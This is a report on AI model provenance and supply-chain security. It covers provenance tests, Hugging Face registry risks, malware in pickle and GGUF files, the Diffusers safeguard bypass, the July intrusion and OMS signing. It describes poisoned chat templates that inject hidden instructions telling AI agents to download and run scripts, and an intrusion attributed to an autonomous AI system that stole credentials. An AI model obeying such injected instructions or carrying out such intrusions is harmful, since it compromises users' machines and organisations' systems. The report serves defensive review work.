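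Zhang and Goldstein's own method uses only the weight files, and a reviewer can run it on a modest computer. It starts with the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model stores for its tokens. For the tokens that both models share, it finds the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's. This rotation is essentially random for unrelated models, but for related models it is close to no rotation at all or to a simple reordering of the numbers.

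Pangu's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, differs from Qwen's, so Huawei would have had to replace at least some of the embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein simulated this by deleting the embeddings of a small Qwen model and retraining it with another tokenizer. Their method found no significant link to the original after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, but gave a p-value of 10^-4750 after 3.3 billion. Such a number rules out coincidence, but a reviewer shouldn't take it literally, because the chance that somebody compared the wrong files is far larger.

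### Testing from a model's answers

The suspect model is often available only as an online service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for a link between the suspect and its alleged parent. The tester sends both models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token.

Unrelated models' outputs also match some of the time, so the tester repeats the count with control models that can't be ancestors of the suspect model. Suppose the suspect's outputs match the alleged parent's on 420 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 300. A standard test for comparing two proportions shows whether chance could explain the gap. The tester reports a link only if the match rate is significantly higher for the parent than for every control, with a correction that keeps the overall risk of a chance result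 at 5 percent.

That 5 percent accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. The tester can also be wrong because the controls were poorly chosen or two independent developers used similar data. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90 to 95 percent of the links the tester reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real links. The 5 to 10 percent of reported links that were false are too many for a public accusation but acceptable for deciding which models to examine first. These models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than Pangu. In a test of Pangu, the controls would have to include other models trained on a lot of Chinese text, or an ordinary similarity to Qwen could look like descent from it.

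Comparing models' answers directly is even less reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did. Rare knowledge that two models share can be better evidence. Zhang and Goldstein mention a dispute over a model called Llama3-V, in which the telling evidence came from questions about ancient Chinese oracle-bone characters that another model, MiniCPM, had learned to read.

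### Where the tests fail

| Situation | Tests on weights | Tests on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (training a new model on another model's answers) | Treat the models as independent | May report a link |
| Separate training on the same data | Correctly treat the models as independent | May wrongly report a link |
| Very heavy retraining | Still worked in the cases tested | Lose sensitivity |
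| Shuffling hidden units as a disguise | Defeats the exact test, but not the second version | No effect, because the answers stay the same |

Distillation is the most serious gap in weight tests for security, because the new model can pick up behaviour from the old one without sharing any weights. The developer may therefore have used the old model even if the test finds no match.

Limited evidence suggests that weight-based measures can still identify related models after heavy retraining. *SELF* (2025) describes another such measure, in which unrelated models were always more than 40 units apart. Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen that Alibaba trained extensively on code, was only 21 units from its base. Yoon and colleagues cite 13 trillion tokens of training for Pangu in one passage and 15 trillion in another, both many times what Llemma received.

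Besides shuffling, a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can add random noise to the embeddings, but this works badly. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings, two models fell almost to the level of guessing on a standard exam, and the link was still obvious. But they concede that other combinations of changes might escape their method, and Nikolić and colleagues leave deliberate evasion out of their study. Finding no link is therefore weaker evidence than finding a strong one, especially if the developer had a motive to hide the model's origin.

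### Composer 2, a confirmed case

In March 2026 the coding-software company Cursor released a model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asked for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports his figure more narrowly, as a quarter of the pretraining.

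People asked about the model's origin because of the name left in the product, and the developer's answer settled the question without a statistical test. Cursor later published its training recipe. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the next version, Composer 2.5, again started from Kimi's open weights and continued pretraining on code. Because Cursor did not name the base model at Composer 2's launch, a reviewer assessing it then would not have known to look for security problems in Kimi K2.5.

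### What the companies' records could settle

Huawei's internal model registry could probably resolve the Pangu dispute if it kept the early checkpoints. The first checkpoint would be almost a copy of Qwen's weights if Huawei upcycled Qwen, but would not match them if Huawei started from random weights. Any initial resemblance would fade during training. A reviewer with read access could compare the files without running either model.

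The reviewer would also need evidence that the checkpoints came from the run that produced Pangu, because anyone can generate a file of random numbers and label it "step 0". Digests that an outside party recorded before the accusation on 4 July 2025 would be much more valuable than digests first published afterwards. Attestation during training, as in the Atlas prototype, would have recorded any starting weights as inputs.

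Other internal records would help less. A log showing that Huawei's staff had downloaded Qwen would prove little, since developers routinely download competitors' models to compare them with their own. Bills for computing time would not help either, because the accusers accept that Huawei may have trained the model on trillions of tokens after copying Qwen, and this would cost about as much as the same training starting from random weights.

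Public registry records can help show which model was copied, which the statistical tests cannot. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, nine months before Pangu Pro MoE, so if the two are related, Qwen is unlikely to be the copy. A registry's base-model field, by contrast, contains only what the uploader chose to declare.

Alibaba's training records are useful too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact tests that let a developer use the order in which its own model saw its training documents to check whether someone else trained another model independently. The developer could let outsiders check the result by disclosing only part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests involve running models and take a fair amount of computation, so a read-only reviewer would have to ask Alibaba for a signed report of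 the result.

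## Model registries: Hugging Face in 2026

A reviewer who wants to know where a model came from usually starts with its page in a model registry. Hugging Face runs the largest public registry, which held about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. Each repository is a folder of files with a recorded history, and anyone with an account can create one. Four security incidents there in 2026 involved an impostor, a faulty safety check, malware inside model files and an intrusion into the company's servers.

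### What a registry entry records

| Field | Who supplies it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The account holder | Which account controls the repository |
| Commit history | The registry, from the owner's uploads | The changes that the owner has left on display |
| File digests | The registry | Which bytes the registry claims to hold |
| File format | Visible from the file itself | Whether loading the weights can run code |
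| Base model | The uploader | What the uploader chose to declare |
| Scan result | The registry and security companies | That a scanner found, or didn't find, something it recognizes |
| Downloads and likes | The registry's counters | Very little, because accounts can inflate them |
| Access rights | The owner's settings | Who can download or change the files, though outsiders see only part of this |

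The owner's name is the most useful of these for security, but people who choose models give it little weight. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Only 9.8 percent of the publishers and 12.5 percent of the users rated a known organisation as critical information, compared with 51.2 and 40.3 percent for the model's size. A name proves only which account uploaded the files. To connect the account to a company, a reviewer should follow the link to the registry from the company's own website. Owners can also sign their commits, which gives evidence of a file's origin but not of its safety, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* acknowledges.

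The descriptive fields depend on the uploader's effort and honesty. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found that 67 percent had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. The base-model field links a model to its declared parent, and a reviewer should follow these links back to the first model in the chain. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9 percent of publishers and 31.4 percent of users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. An empty base-model field does not prove that a model has no parent, as Cursor's undeclared use of Kimi K2.5 showed.

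Most access rights aren't public. Outsiders can see whether a model is "gated", meaning that users need permission to download it, but not which members of an organisation may upload new weights. Hugging Face offers organisations audit logs and access controls for groups of members, so a reviewer can ask the publisher for an export of both.

### Branches, commits and abandoned names

Most programs that download a model ask for the branch called "main". A branch name is a pointer that moves to the newest commit whenever the owner uploads something. A commit ID always refers to the same set of files. In this invented example, the owner changes a model between two downloads:

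```
3 March    commit 4e1a   first upload
9 March    commit 9c07   configuration replaced

request for "main" on 5 March     ->  4e1a
request for "main" on 12 March    ->  9c07
request for 4e1a on either day    ->  4e1a
```

A reviewer who approves "main" on 5 March has therefore approved files that users stop receiving on 9 March. The approval should name the full commit ID, and the program that loads the model should request that commit. The reviewer should also record the SHA-256 digest of each weights file, because Git, the version-control system behind these repositories, normally uses the weaker SHA-1 for commit IDs.

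A repository's commit history is weaker evidence than a transparency log because the owner can squash many commits into one, which removes the intermediate versions. A reviewer who saved an old commit ID can at least notice that it has disappeared. Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets, which keep no versions, so files there have no commit to pin.

Pinning also protects against the reuse of abandoned account names. When a developer deletes an account, a stranger may be able to register the same name and recreate a repository at the old address. Any program that still requests that address without specifying a commit then receives the stranger's files. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 and called it model namespace reuse. A program that requests the original commit gets either the original files or an error.

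Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and, according to Laufer and colleagues, gave that date to every older model. If a model that people were already using in 2021 has a creation date in 2025, somebody has probably re-created the repository.

### Approvals in private registries

Many companies copy models into a private registry and let their staff use only approved versions. Moving a version from testing to production is called promotion, and products record it differently. Amazon's SageMaker registry marks each version as pending, approved or rejected. In MLflow, an open-source registry, a team can attach an alias such as "champion" to a version and later point it at another one. Because an alias can move, a reviewer needs to check which version it pointed to on the date in question.

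An approval record proves that an account with the right permissions changed a field. To count as evidence of a security check, it also needs the digest of the approved files, the approver's name and a link to any tests the approver relied on. Sometimes there is no human approver. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives a rule that automatically refuses any model Hugging Face's scan hasn't marked "SAFE". An approval under that rule adds no evidence beyond the scan.

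### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

The danger of loading a model depends partly on its file format. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, long used it by default for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out in order. Some instructions import a Python function, and one called REDUCE runs it. An attacker can put a few extra instructions ahead of the weights:

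```
GLOBAL    import the function "exec"
          supply the attacker's code as text
REDUCE    run "exec" on that text
          load the weights as usual
```

An attacker's code in a pickle file runs as soon as someone loads the file, and the model then works normally. A reviewer can list the file's instructions without running them by using pickletools, a standard Python tool.

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains only a description of the model's tensors (its arrays of weights) and their values, and the loader rejects any file with bytes left over after the declared tensors. Hugging Face notes that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format.

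GGUF is the usual format for running language models on a personal computer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes its layout as a header and a metadata table, followed by a tensor table and then the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts that the tables point to and ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can append an entire program there without affecting the model.

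The metadata in a GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The template runs before every reply and can insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. Models in the other two formats normally store the template in a separate file such as `tokenizer_config.json`, so a digest or signature that covers only the weights leaves out a file that can change the model's behaviour.

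Pillar Security (2025) warned about poisoned GGUF templates more than a year before anyone reported them in real attacks on Hugging Face. It found that an attacker could make the registry's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Reviewers should therefore extract the template from the file users will load. Pillar Security reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally. According to Pillar Security, the platforms did not class it as a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet models.

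Repositories can also contain ordinary Python code. Some model designs need custom code to load, and a configuration file specifies where the library can find it. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run such code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. A reviewer should read every script in the repository and search the user's own software for that setting.

### What the malware scanners miss

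Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file at each commit. A missing badge doesn't mean a file is clean, because the scan may be pending or may have failed. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight, so it would exceed that limit if stored in one file.

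A separate scan lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher named Zanki, who criticizes the scanner for relying on a blacklist of dangerous functions, which can't keep up with new attacks. A list of permitted functions would be stricter but would also reject harmless files that use an unusual function.

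Attackers can also wrap a file so that the scanner can't open it. halaali198's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes malware inside a TAR archive, which PyTorch could load but the site's scanners could not read. Nobody seems to have confirmed the account, but it describes a clue that is easy to check, a file size of only 10.2 kilobytes for a supposed 24-layer language model.

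Scanners also disagree about which models are dangerous. The security company JFrog supplies one of the scanners on Hugging Face, but its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face may mark a model dangerous when JFrog's own product doesn't, or the reverse. One reason is that code inside a weights file is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* points out. A review should name the scanner and the date and list the result for each file, since a single "passed" leaves out these differences.

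### The repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. On 7 May a security company found malware in an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes.

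The impostor had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a file called `start.bat` or `loader.py`. The loader's `_verify_checksum_integrity` function turned off the security check on web connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, but verified nothing. On Windows, that command led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

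HiddenLayer considers the popularity figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. These names are strong evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence that the downloads were. The number of people who ran the loader is unknown.

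The owner field alone would have exposed the imitation, because OpenAI's model was at openai/privacy-filter. Pinning a commit would not have helped, since the harmful command was on another website, where the attacker could replace it without changing any file or digest in the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that a different account had uploaded on 24 April. Their loader was nearly identical and contacted the same web address.

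An older account is not necessarily trustworthy either. In late November, JFrog found 175 Hugging Face accounts that hosted 3,501 pages promoting fake game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that most of the accounts dated from the previous year, although the attackers had created all the pages on one day. The campaign's accounts had also given one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is similar to a like.

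### Diffusers: checking one file and loading another

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, with roughly seven million downloads a month. The security firm Zafran found that a crafted repository could run its own code through the library even if the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another.

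The library first requested the configuration file from the registry and checked whether it called for custom code. It then made a second request for the files it would load. In one attack, the owner of a repository changed the configuration between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. An attacker would need luck to hit a particular user, but the owner of a popular repository could briefly publish a malicious configuration, restore the clean one, and attack users who happened to be downloading the model for the first time.

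A reviewer who looked at the repository later would find only the clean configuration, although the commit history would still contain the two changes unless the owner had removed them. Pinning a commit should have protected a user from this attack, because both requests would have returned the same configuration.

Pinning would not have stopped a second attack. If the user hadn't asked for any custom code, the library turned the missing value into a filename, `None.py`, and looked for that file in the repository. The safety check used a different code path and did not detect the file, though a reviewer could have spotted its odd name. In a third variant, loading a model from a copy on the user's disk skipped the check, which is a particular concern for companies that keep local copies of approved models.

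Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version of Diffusers, 0.38.0, on 1 May. The correction moved the check to the step that loads the code. A reviewer should look up the Diffusers version in the lock file, because before 0.38.0 the setting `trust_remote_code=False` did not reliably prevent a repository's code from running. According to Zafran, Hugging Face has acknowledged a similar flaw in Transformers, its library for language models.

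### Malspark's scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November, Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported five malicious ones. All five contained GGUF files and advertised "uncensored" models. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. On 26 November the account replaced the models' clean chat templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Pasting that line into a terminal would extract and start the hidden program. Düzgün found that the program could steal passwords, record the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that antivirus engines and pickle scanners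 raised no alert on the live files.

The timdedid models targeted AI agents, programs that let a model operate the user's computer. When a message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

A reviewer could have found Mir2k's program with simple arithmetic. The tables at the start of a GGUF file give the position where the last tensor ends, and the registry lists the file's size. With invented figures:

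```
start of the weights                    6,000,000
length up to the end of the last tensor 5,200,000,000
expected file size                      5,206,000,000
size listed in the registry             5,217,470,000
unexplained bytes                          11,470,000
```

This check doesn't require running the model or downloading the whole file. It also works when the attacker has compressed the hidden program, as Mir2k did in one of the models to remove any pattern an antivirus scanner might recognize.

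The scan's findings come from one researcher, and outsiders have confirmed only some of them. On 29 November KIberblick queried Hugging Face and found that it had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick also found a timdedid model with 173 downloads on Ollama, another service that distributes models. Its SHA-256 digest matched one that Düzgün had published for a malicious file. These checks confirm that the file exists and that Hugging Face acted on the report. KIberblick did not analyse the malware, and ThreatRoundup's article summarizes Düzgün's, so the description of what the hidden program does depends on Düzgün alone.

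The headline figure of more than 2,400 victims is too strong. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads, but one person can download a file several times or never open it. The ratio of five in 3.27 million also does not measure how common malicious models are, because Düzgün describes a search for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, which would not necessarily find a malicious loader like the one in the fake Privacy Filter.

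Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the hidden program without the template that activates it. Disabling a repository does not remove those copies, and it blocks reviewers from seeing the files and history. A company that keeps the digests of every model it installs can still search for a match.

### The July intrusion

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder got in with a malicious dataset. The company's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and this one exploited a loader that ran code from the dataset and a template in a configuration file. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but did not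 yet know which model it used. By late July, Infosecurity Magazine was attributing the intrusion to OpenAI's models.

Thousands of organisations download models from Hugging Face, so the most pressing question was whether the intruder had altered any. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (demonstration apps hosted on the site), and that its own container images and software packages were "verified clean". The first statement is weaker, because investigators may find no evidence of tampering without having checked every file.

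Hugging Face said it investigated by using a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and by calling in outside forensic specialists. But its disclosure contains no file digests, no explanation of how it checked the models or packages, and no report from the specialists. The company also didn't specify there whether the stolen credentials would have allowed someone to change model files. Readers therefore had to trust the company's conclusion. It may well be right, since an attacker who altered a popular model would have risked discovery by anyone with an older copy.

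An outsider who recorded a model's digests before the intrusion can test the claim for that model. The outsider should hash a fresh download, because the digest on the web page comes from the registry under investigation. If the result differs from the old digest, the commit history may show an ordinary update, which the publisher can confirm. A changed file with no matching commit would be strong evidence of tampering.

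Old digests could come from a company's deployment records, a bill of materials or a signed release manifest. A copy of the weights on a disk kept offline since June would also work. The comparison can't reveal a file that the intruder altered and then restored, unless someone kept the altered version. It also covers only models whose digests somebody saved. The large public snapshot by Laufer and colleagues would not help, because the fields they describe include names, dates and download counts but no file digests. If an organisation independent of Hugging Face regularly published the digests of popular models, anyone could repeat the check after the next intrusion.

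### Flagged models in other people's software

A warning on a registry page does not reach everyone who uses the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged for unsafe file formats, backdoors or other risks. They then searched GitHub for the models' names:

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number |
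|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub repository | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub repositories that named them | 5,040 |
| Software packages from those repositories | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from flagged models | 419 |
| Hugging Face Spaces that used them | 1,239 |

One text classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-student, appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of the 24 had switched to safetensors, and scanners had not examined most of the others.

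These numbers measure exposure, and the harm may be much smaller. Naming a model in code does not mean the program loads it, and a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The flagged model named most often was a tiny test model that belongs to Hugging Face, and the one with the most fine-tuned versions was Ultralytics' YOLO11.

Nguyen and colleagues also analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers used the flagged models. None of the patterns included checking the model's origin or trying to remove unsafe content, and some developers had turned on `trust_remote_code` in the same line that loaded the model. The method finds only common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful developers, as well as any who check digests in a separate deployment script. A reviewer therefore has reason to search both an organisation's registry and its code for model names,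 because a program that fetches a model directly from Hugging Face bypasses any approvals the private registry records.

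## Signed release manifests: OpenSSF Model Signing and NVIDIA's catalogue

A signed release manifest lets a user check a downloaded model against digests from the publisher instead of the registry. A common format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The project released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced the specification that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

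### The file list and the signature bundle

The tool pairs the path of each file in the model's folder with the file's digest. Sigstore's documentation for this step, *model_signing.hashing*, lists SHA-256 as the default hash function and BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 as alternatives. For very large files, the signer can have the tool hash 1 GB pieces in parallel and list each piece separately. This makes hashing faster but the manifest longer, since a 50 GB weights file would have 50 entries.

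One signature covers the entire list. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. A single list also lets users check only the files they need, as CoSAI points out, which helps when a publisher offers the same weights in several formats.

The tool stores the signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format. That file has three layers:

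| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Statement (innermost) | The file paths and their digests |
| Envelope | The statement and the signature on it |
| Bundle (outermost) | The envelope and the material for checking the signature, such as a certificate |

Descriptions of the format differ on where the list is stored. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's introductory guide, puts it in the statement's subject. In the tutorial *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, the verifier reads the list from the predicate and also checks one digest for the whole model. A reviewer who inspects a signature file by hand should look in both places.

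The format also allows optional annotations, but the tool did not yet support them when Maruseac and colleagues announced the specification. They planned to add details such as the training data and the hardware. A basic manifest therefore identifies the files but does not describe how they were made.

### Checking a release of four files

In this invented release, short codes stand for digests:

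```
config.json             a41
tokenizer.json          0c8
chat_template.jinja     2b7
model.safetensors       f93

signer: releases@example.org, logged in through Google
```

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the chat template. A user then runs the tool and tells it which signer and login provider to expect. The tool finds a valid signature from that signer, because the attacker hasn't touched the signature file. It then hashes the four files and gets a41, 0c8, 6de and f93. The third digest should be 2b7, so verification fails.

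The attacker could try to hide the change, but most attempts fail another check:

| Attacker's action | Expected signer? | Valid signature? | Digests match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the template | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also writes 6de into the manifest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Also signs the new manifest with another account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Substitutes a complete older release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

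The tool rejects the first three but accepts the older release, which the publisher really did sign.

According to Sigstore's *Releases*, a bug in version 1.0 of the command-line tool made it report success even when verification had failed. The tool also returned the exit code for success, which is often all an automated pipeline checks, so a pipeline could have installed an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A reviewer who finds "verification passed" in an old log should check which version produced it.

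### Files outside the manifest

By default, the tool leaves out the files that Git uses for version control. Signers can also exclude any other file or folder. Sigstore's example excludes `README.md`, which is the model card on Hugging Face. The card has no effect on the weights, but the impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter used one to tell people to run malware. If a publisher excludes the card, an intruder can add such an instruction without invalidating the signature.

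Since version 1.1.0, the signature has included a list of the files the signer ignored, and the tool can skip the same files during verification. Users then don't have to list the files again, but they may never notice that the signer left out a Python script. A reviewer should read the list and ask about any file that the model or its software will load.

Adding a file after signing normally causes a mismatch. Version 1.1.0 introduced the `--ignore_unsigned_files` option, which makes the tool accept extra files. A company might use it to keep its own notes beside a model, but an attacker could then add a script to the folder too. Reviewers can search deployment scripts for this option. They should also search for `--allow_symlinks`, because without it the tool stops with an error when it finds a symbolic link (an entry that points to a file stored elsewhere).

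The manifest also doesn't cover quantized copies, or anything that a script fetches from another website.

### Keys, certificates and login identities

OMS allows several ways of signing, which differ in whom the verifier has to trust:

| | Long-lived key | Ordinary certificate | Short-lived Sigstore certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier needs beforehand | The publisher's public key | The authority's root certificate and the publisher's name | The signer's identity and login provider |
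| Verifier trusts | Whoever supplied the key | The certificate authority | The login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority |
| What a thief needs | The private key | The private key | The login account or control of the workflow |
| How long theft is useful | Until verifiers stop accepting the key | Until the certificate expires or they stop accepting it | Until the owner regains control |
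| Public log of signatures | No | No | Yes |

Publishers can also issue their own certificates, but then no outside authority confirms their name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this. For long-lived keys, the tool supports hardware devices that hold the private key. An attacker who breaks into the publisher's computer might still be able to use such a device, but would find it much harder to copy the key.

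With Sigstore, a developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated workflow proves its identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, so stealing the private key afterwards is nearly useless. But anyone who takes over the login account or the workflow can request a new certificate, much as the TanStack malware used the project's own publishing identity.

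The OpenSSF Model Signing tool records Sigstore signatures in a transparency log. The log helps only if somebody checks it for unexpected entries, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far in claiming that recording signatures this way prevents a rogue insider from releasing models that appear to come from the company. Sigstore advises signers to check the log, but its automatic monitor was still in development in October 2025. A reviewer should ask the publisher who checks the log and what they did about the last unexpected entry.

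A company can also run a private version of Sigstore, which keeps the names of unreleased models out of a public log. But the company then controls both the certificate authority and the log, so a reviewer should treat the log as the company's own record.

### Why the verifier must know whom to expect

Anybody with an account at one of the login providers can get a Sigstore certificate, so the impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could have produced a valid signature under an invented name. The tool therefore has no default identity to check against, and the user has to supply one. The user should get it from the publisher's own website or a contract, not from the model's page or the signature file, because an impostor would write both.

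The login provider is part of the identity. If a publisher signs as releases@example.org through Google, a verifier who accepts that address from any provider relies on every provider to confirm email addresses properly.

For automated signing on GitHub, the identity consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch. A reviewer should compare all three, because only the branch name revealed that the Red Hat packages were malicious.

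### NVIDIA's catalogue and wider use

The largest deployment that the project's members describe is NVIDIA's NGC Catalog, a registry of models and other software for the company's processors. In CoSAI's paper, NVIDIA says it has shipped every model it publishes there with an OMS signature since March 2025. HiddenLayer gives a similar account and adds that Google was working on a prototype. NVIDIA and HiddenLayer both helped develop the format, so neither is an independent source.

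An outsider can partly test the claim by checking a random sample of NVIDIA's models in the catalogue for signatures. The claim covers only NVIDIA's own models, so those from other publishers may not be signed. NVIDIA describes NGC as the first major hub to offer "verifiable model trust at scale". Users can check the signatures, but how much protection the signatures provide depends on how many users do so.

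The catalogue's oldest signatures may need special handling, since NVIDIA began signing a month before version 1.0 of the tool came out. Version 1.0.1 restored support for signatures already in use that had been made in an earlier, experimental format, and deliberately reproduces that format's bugs. The release notes don't name the publisher of those signatures. If a 2025 signature fails verification, a reviewer should try a version of the tool that supports the older format before suspecting tampering.

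Download counts suggest that few people use the tool. DepScope's *model-signing* (2025), a page on a site that rates software packages, lists 1,584 downloads a week. Hugging Face's Diffusers library has about a thousand times as many. The count is only a rough guide to use, because one download can serve a whole company and automated systems may download the tool repeatedly. It also doesn't show whether people use the tool to sign models or to verify them.

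Other signs point to an early stage. The tool's package information still listed it as "Alpha" in October 2025, six months after the first stable release. Red Hat distributes its own build, which PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) labelled a technology preview in April 2026.

### CoSAI's three stages of adoption

CoSAI's 2025 paper on signing divides adoption into three levels:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What a user can check |
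|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files | Whether the files changed after signing |
| 2. Chaining and lineage | Also the links to earlier models and other dependencies | Which models this one declares as ancestors |
| 3. Structured attestations | Also details of the training process, properties and compliance | Whether the model meets the user's own written policy |

The OMS tool mainly provides level 1. At level 2, Cursor's release of Composer 2 would have included a signed link to Kimi K2.5 only if Cursor had chosen to declare it. The training details at level 3 also depend on the developer choosing to declare them, unless an independent party or trusted hardware supplies them.

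At every level, CoSAI recommends that users write a deployment policy, which their software applies automatically. The policy might name the accepted signers and reject all pickle files, even signed ones. A reviewer can compare the policy with the log of deployed models.

CoSAI expects companies at different levels to work together, and recommends falling back to simpler checks when, for example, a company at level 3 receives a model from a supplier at level 1. But if the software accepts a level 1 signature whenever the fuller attestations are missing, an attacker with a stolen signing key can avoid the stricter checks by leaving out the attestations. It is safer to set the required level separately for each supplier, so that missing attestations from a supplier that normally provides them block the installation.

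The paper also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. This seems wrong. A signature can help a publisher show that someone else altered a model, but if the model was defective when it was signed, the signature ties the publisher to the defect.

### Checking at download and checking at load

Google (2025) wrote at the tool's release that users could verify that an application's model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This is true only if the developers signed the model before anyone could alter it and the application checks the same bytes it loads.

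Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking a model's signature at each use, including when a company deploys the model or builds another model from it, because the model can change after an earlier check. For example, if a company verifies a model and then stores it on a shared disk, anyone with write access to the disk can change the model before the company loads it.

Even if a program checks a file just before loading it, an attacker can replace the file between the two steps if the program reads it once to hash it and again to load it, much as in the attack on Diffusers' configuration check. To prevent this, the program can read the file into memory once, then hash that copy and load the model from it. A reviewer can tell which method a company uses by reading its loading script.

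Frequent checks take time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. The paper proposes loading the weights into the GPU and hashing them there. Thousands of GPU threads each hash an 8,192-byte block, and the GPU combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

The weights of different layers are usually scattered across the GPU's memory. Sentry can copy them into one continuous block to hash them, but this doubles the memory needed. Its better method uses a table of addresses to hash each layer in place. For GPT2-XL, which takes up 8.6 GB, this needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

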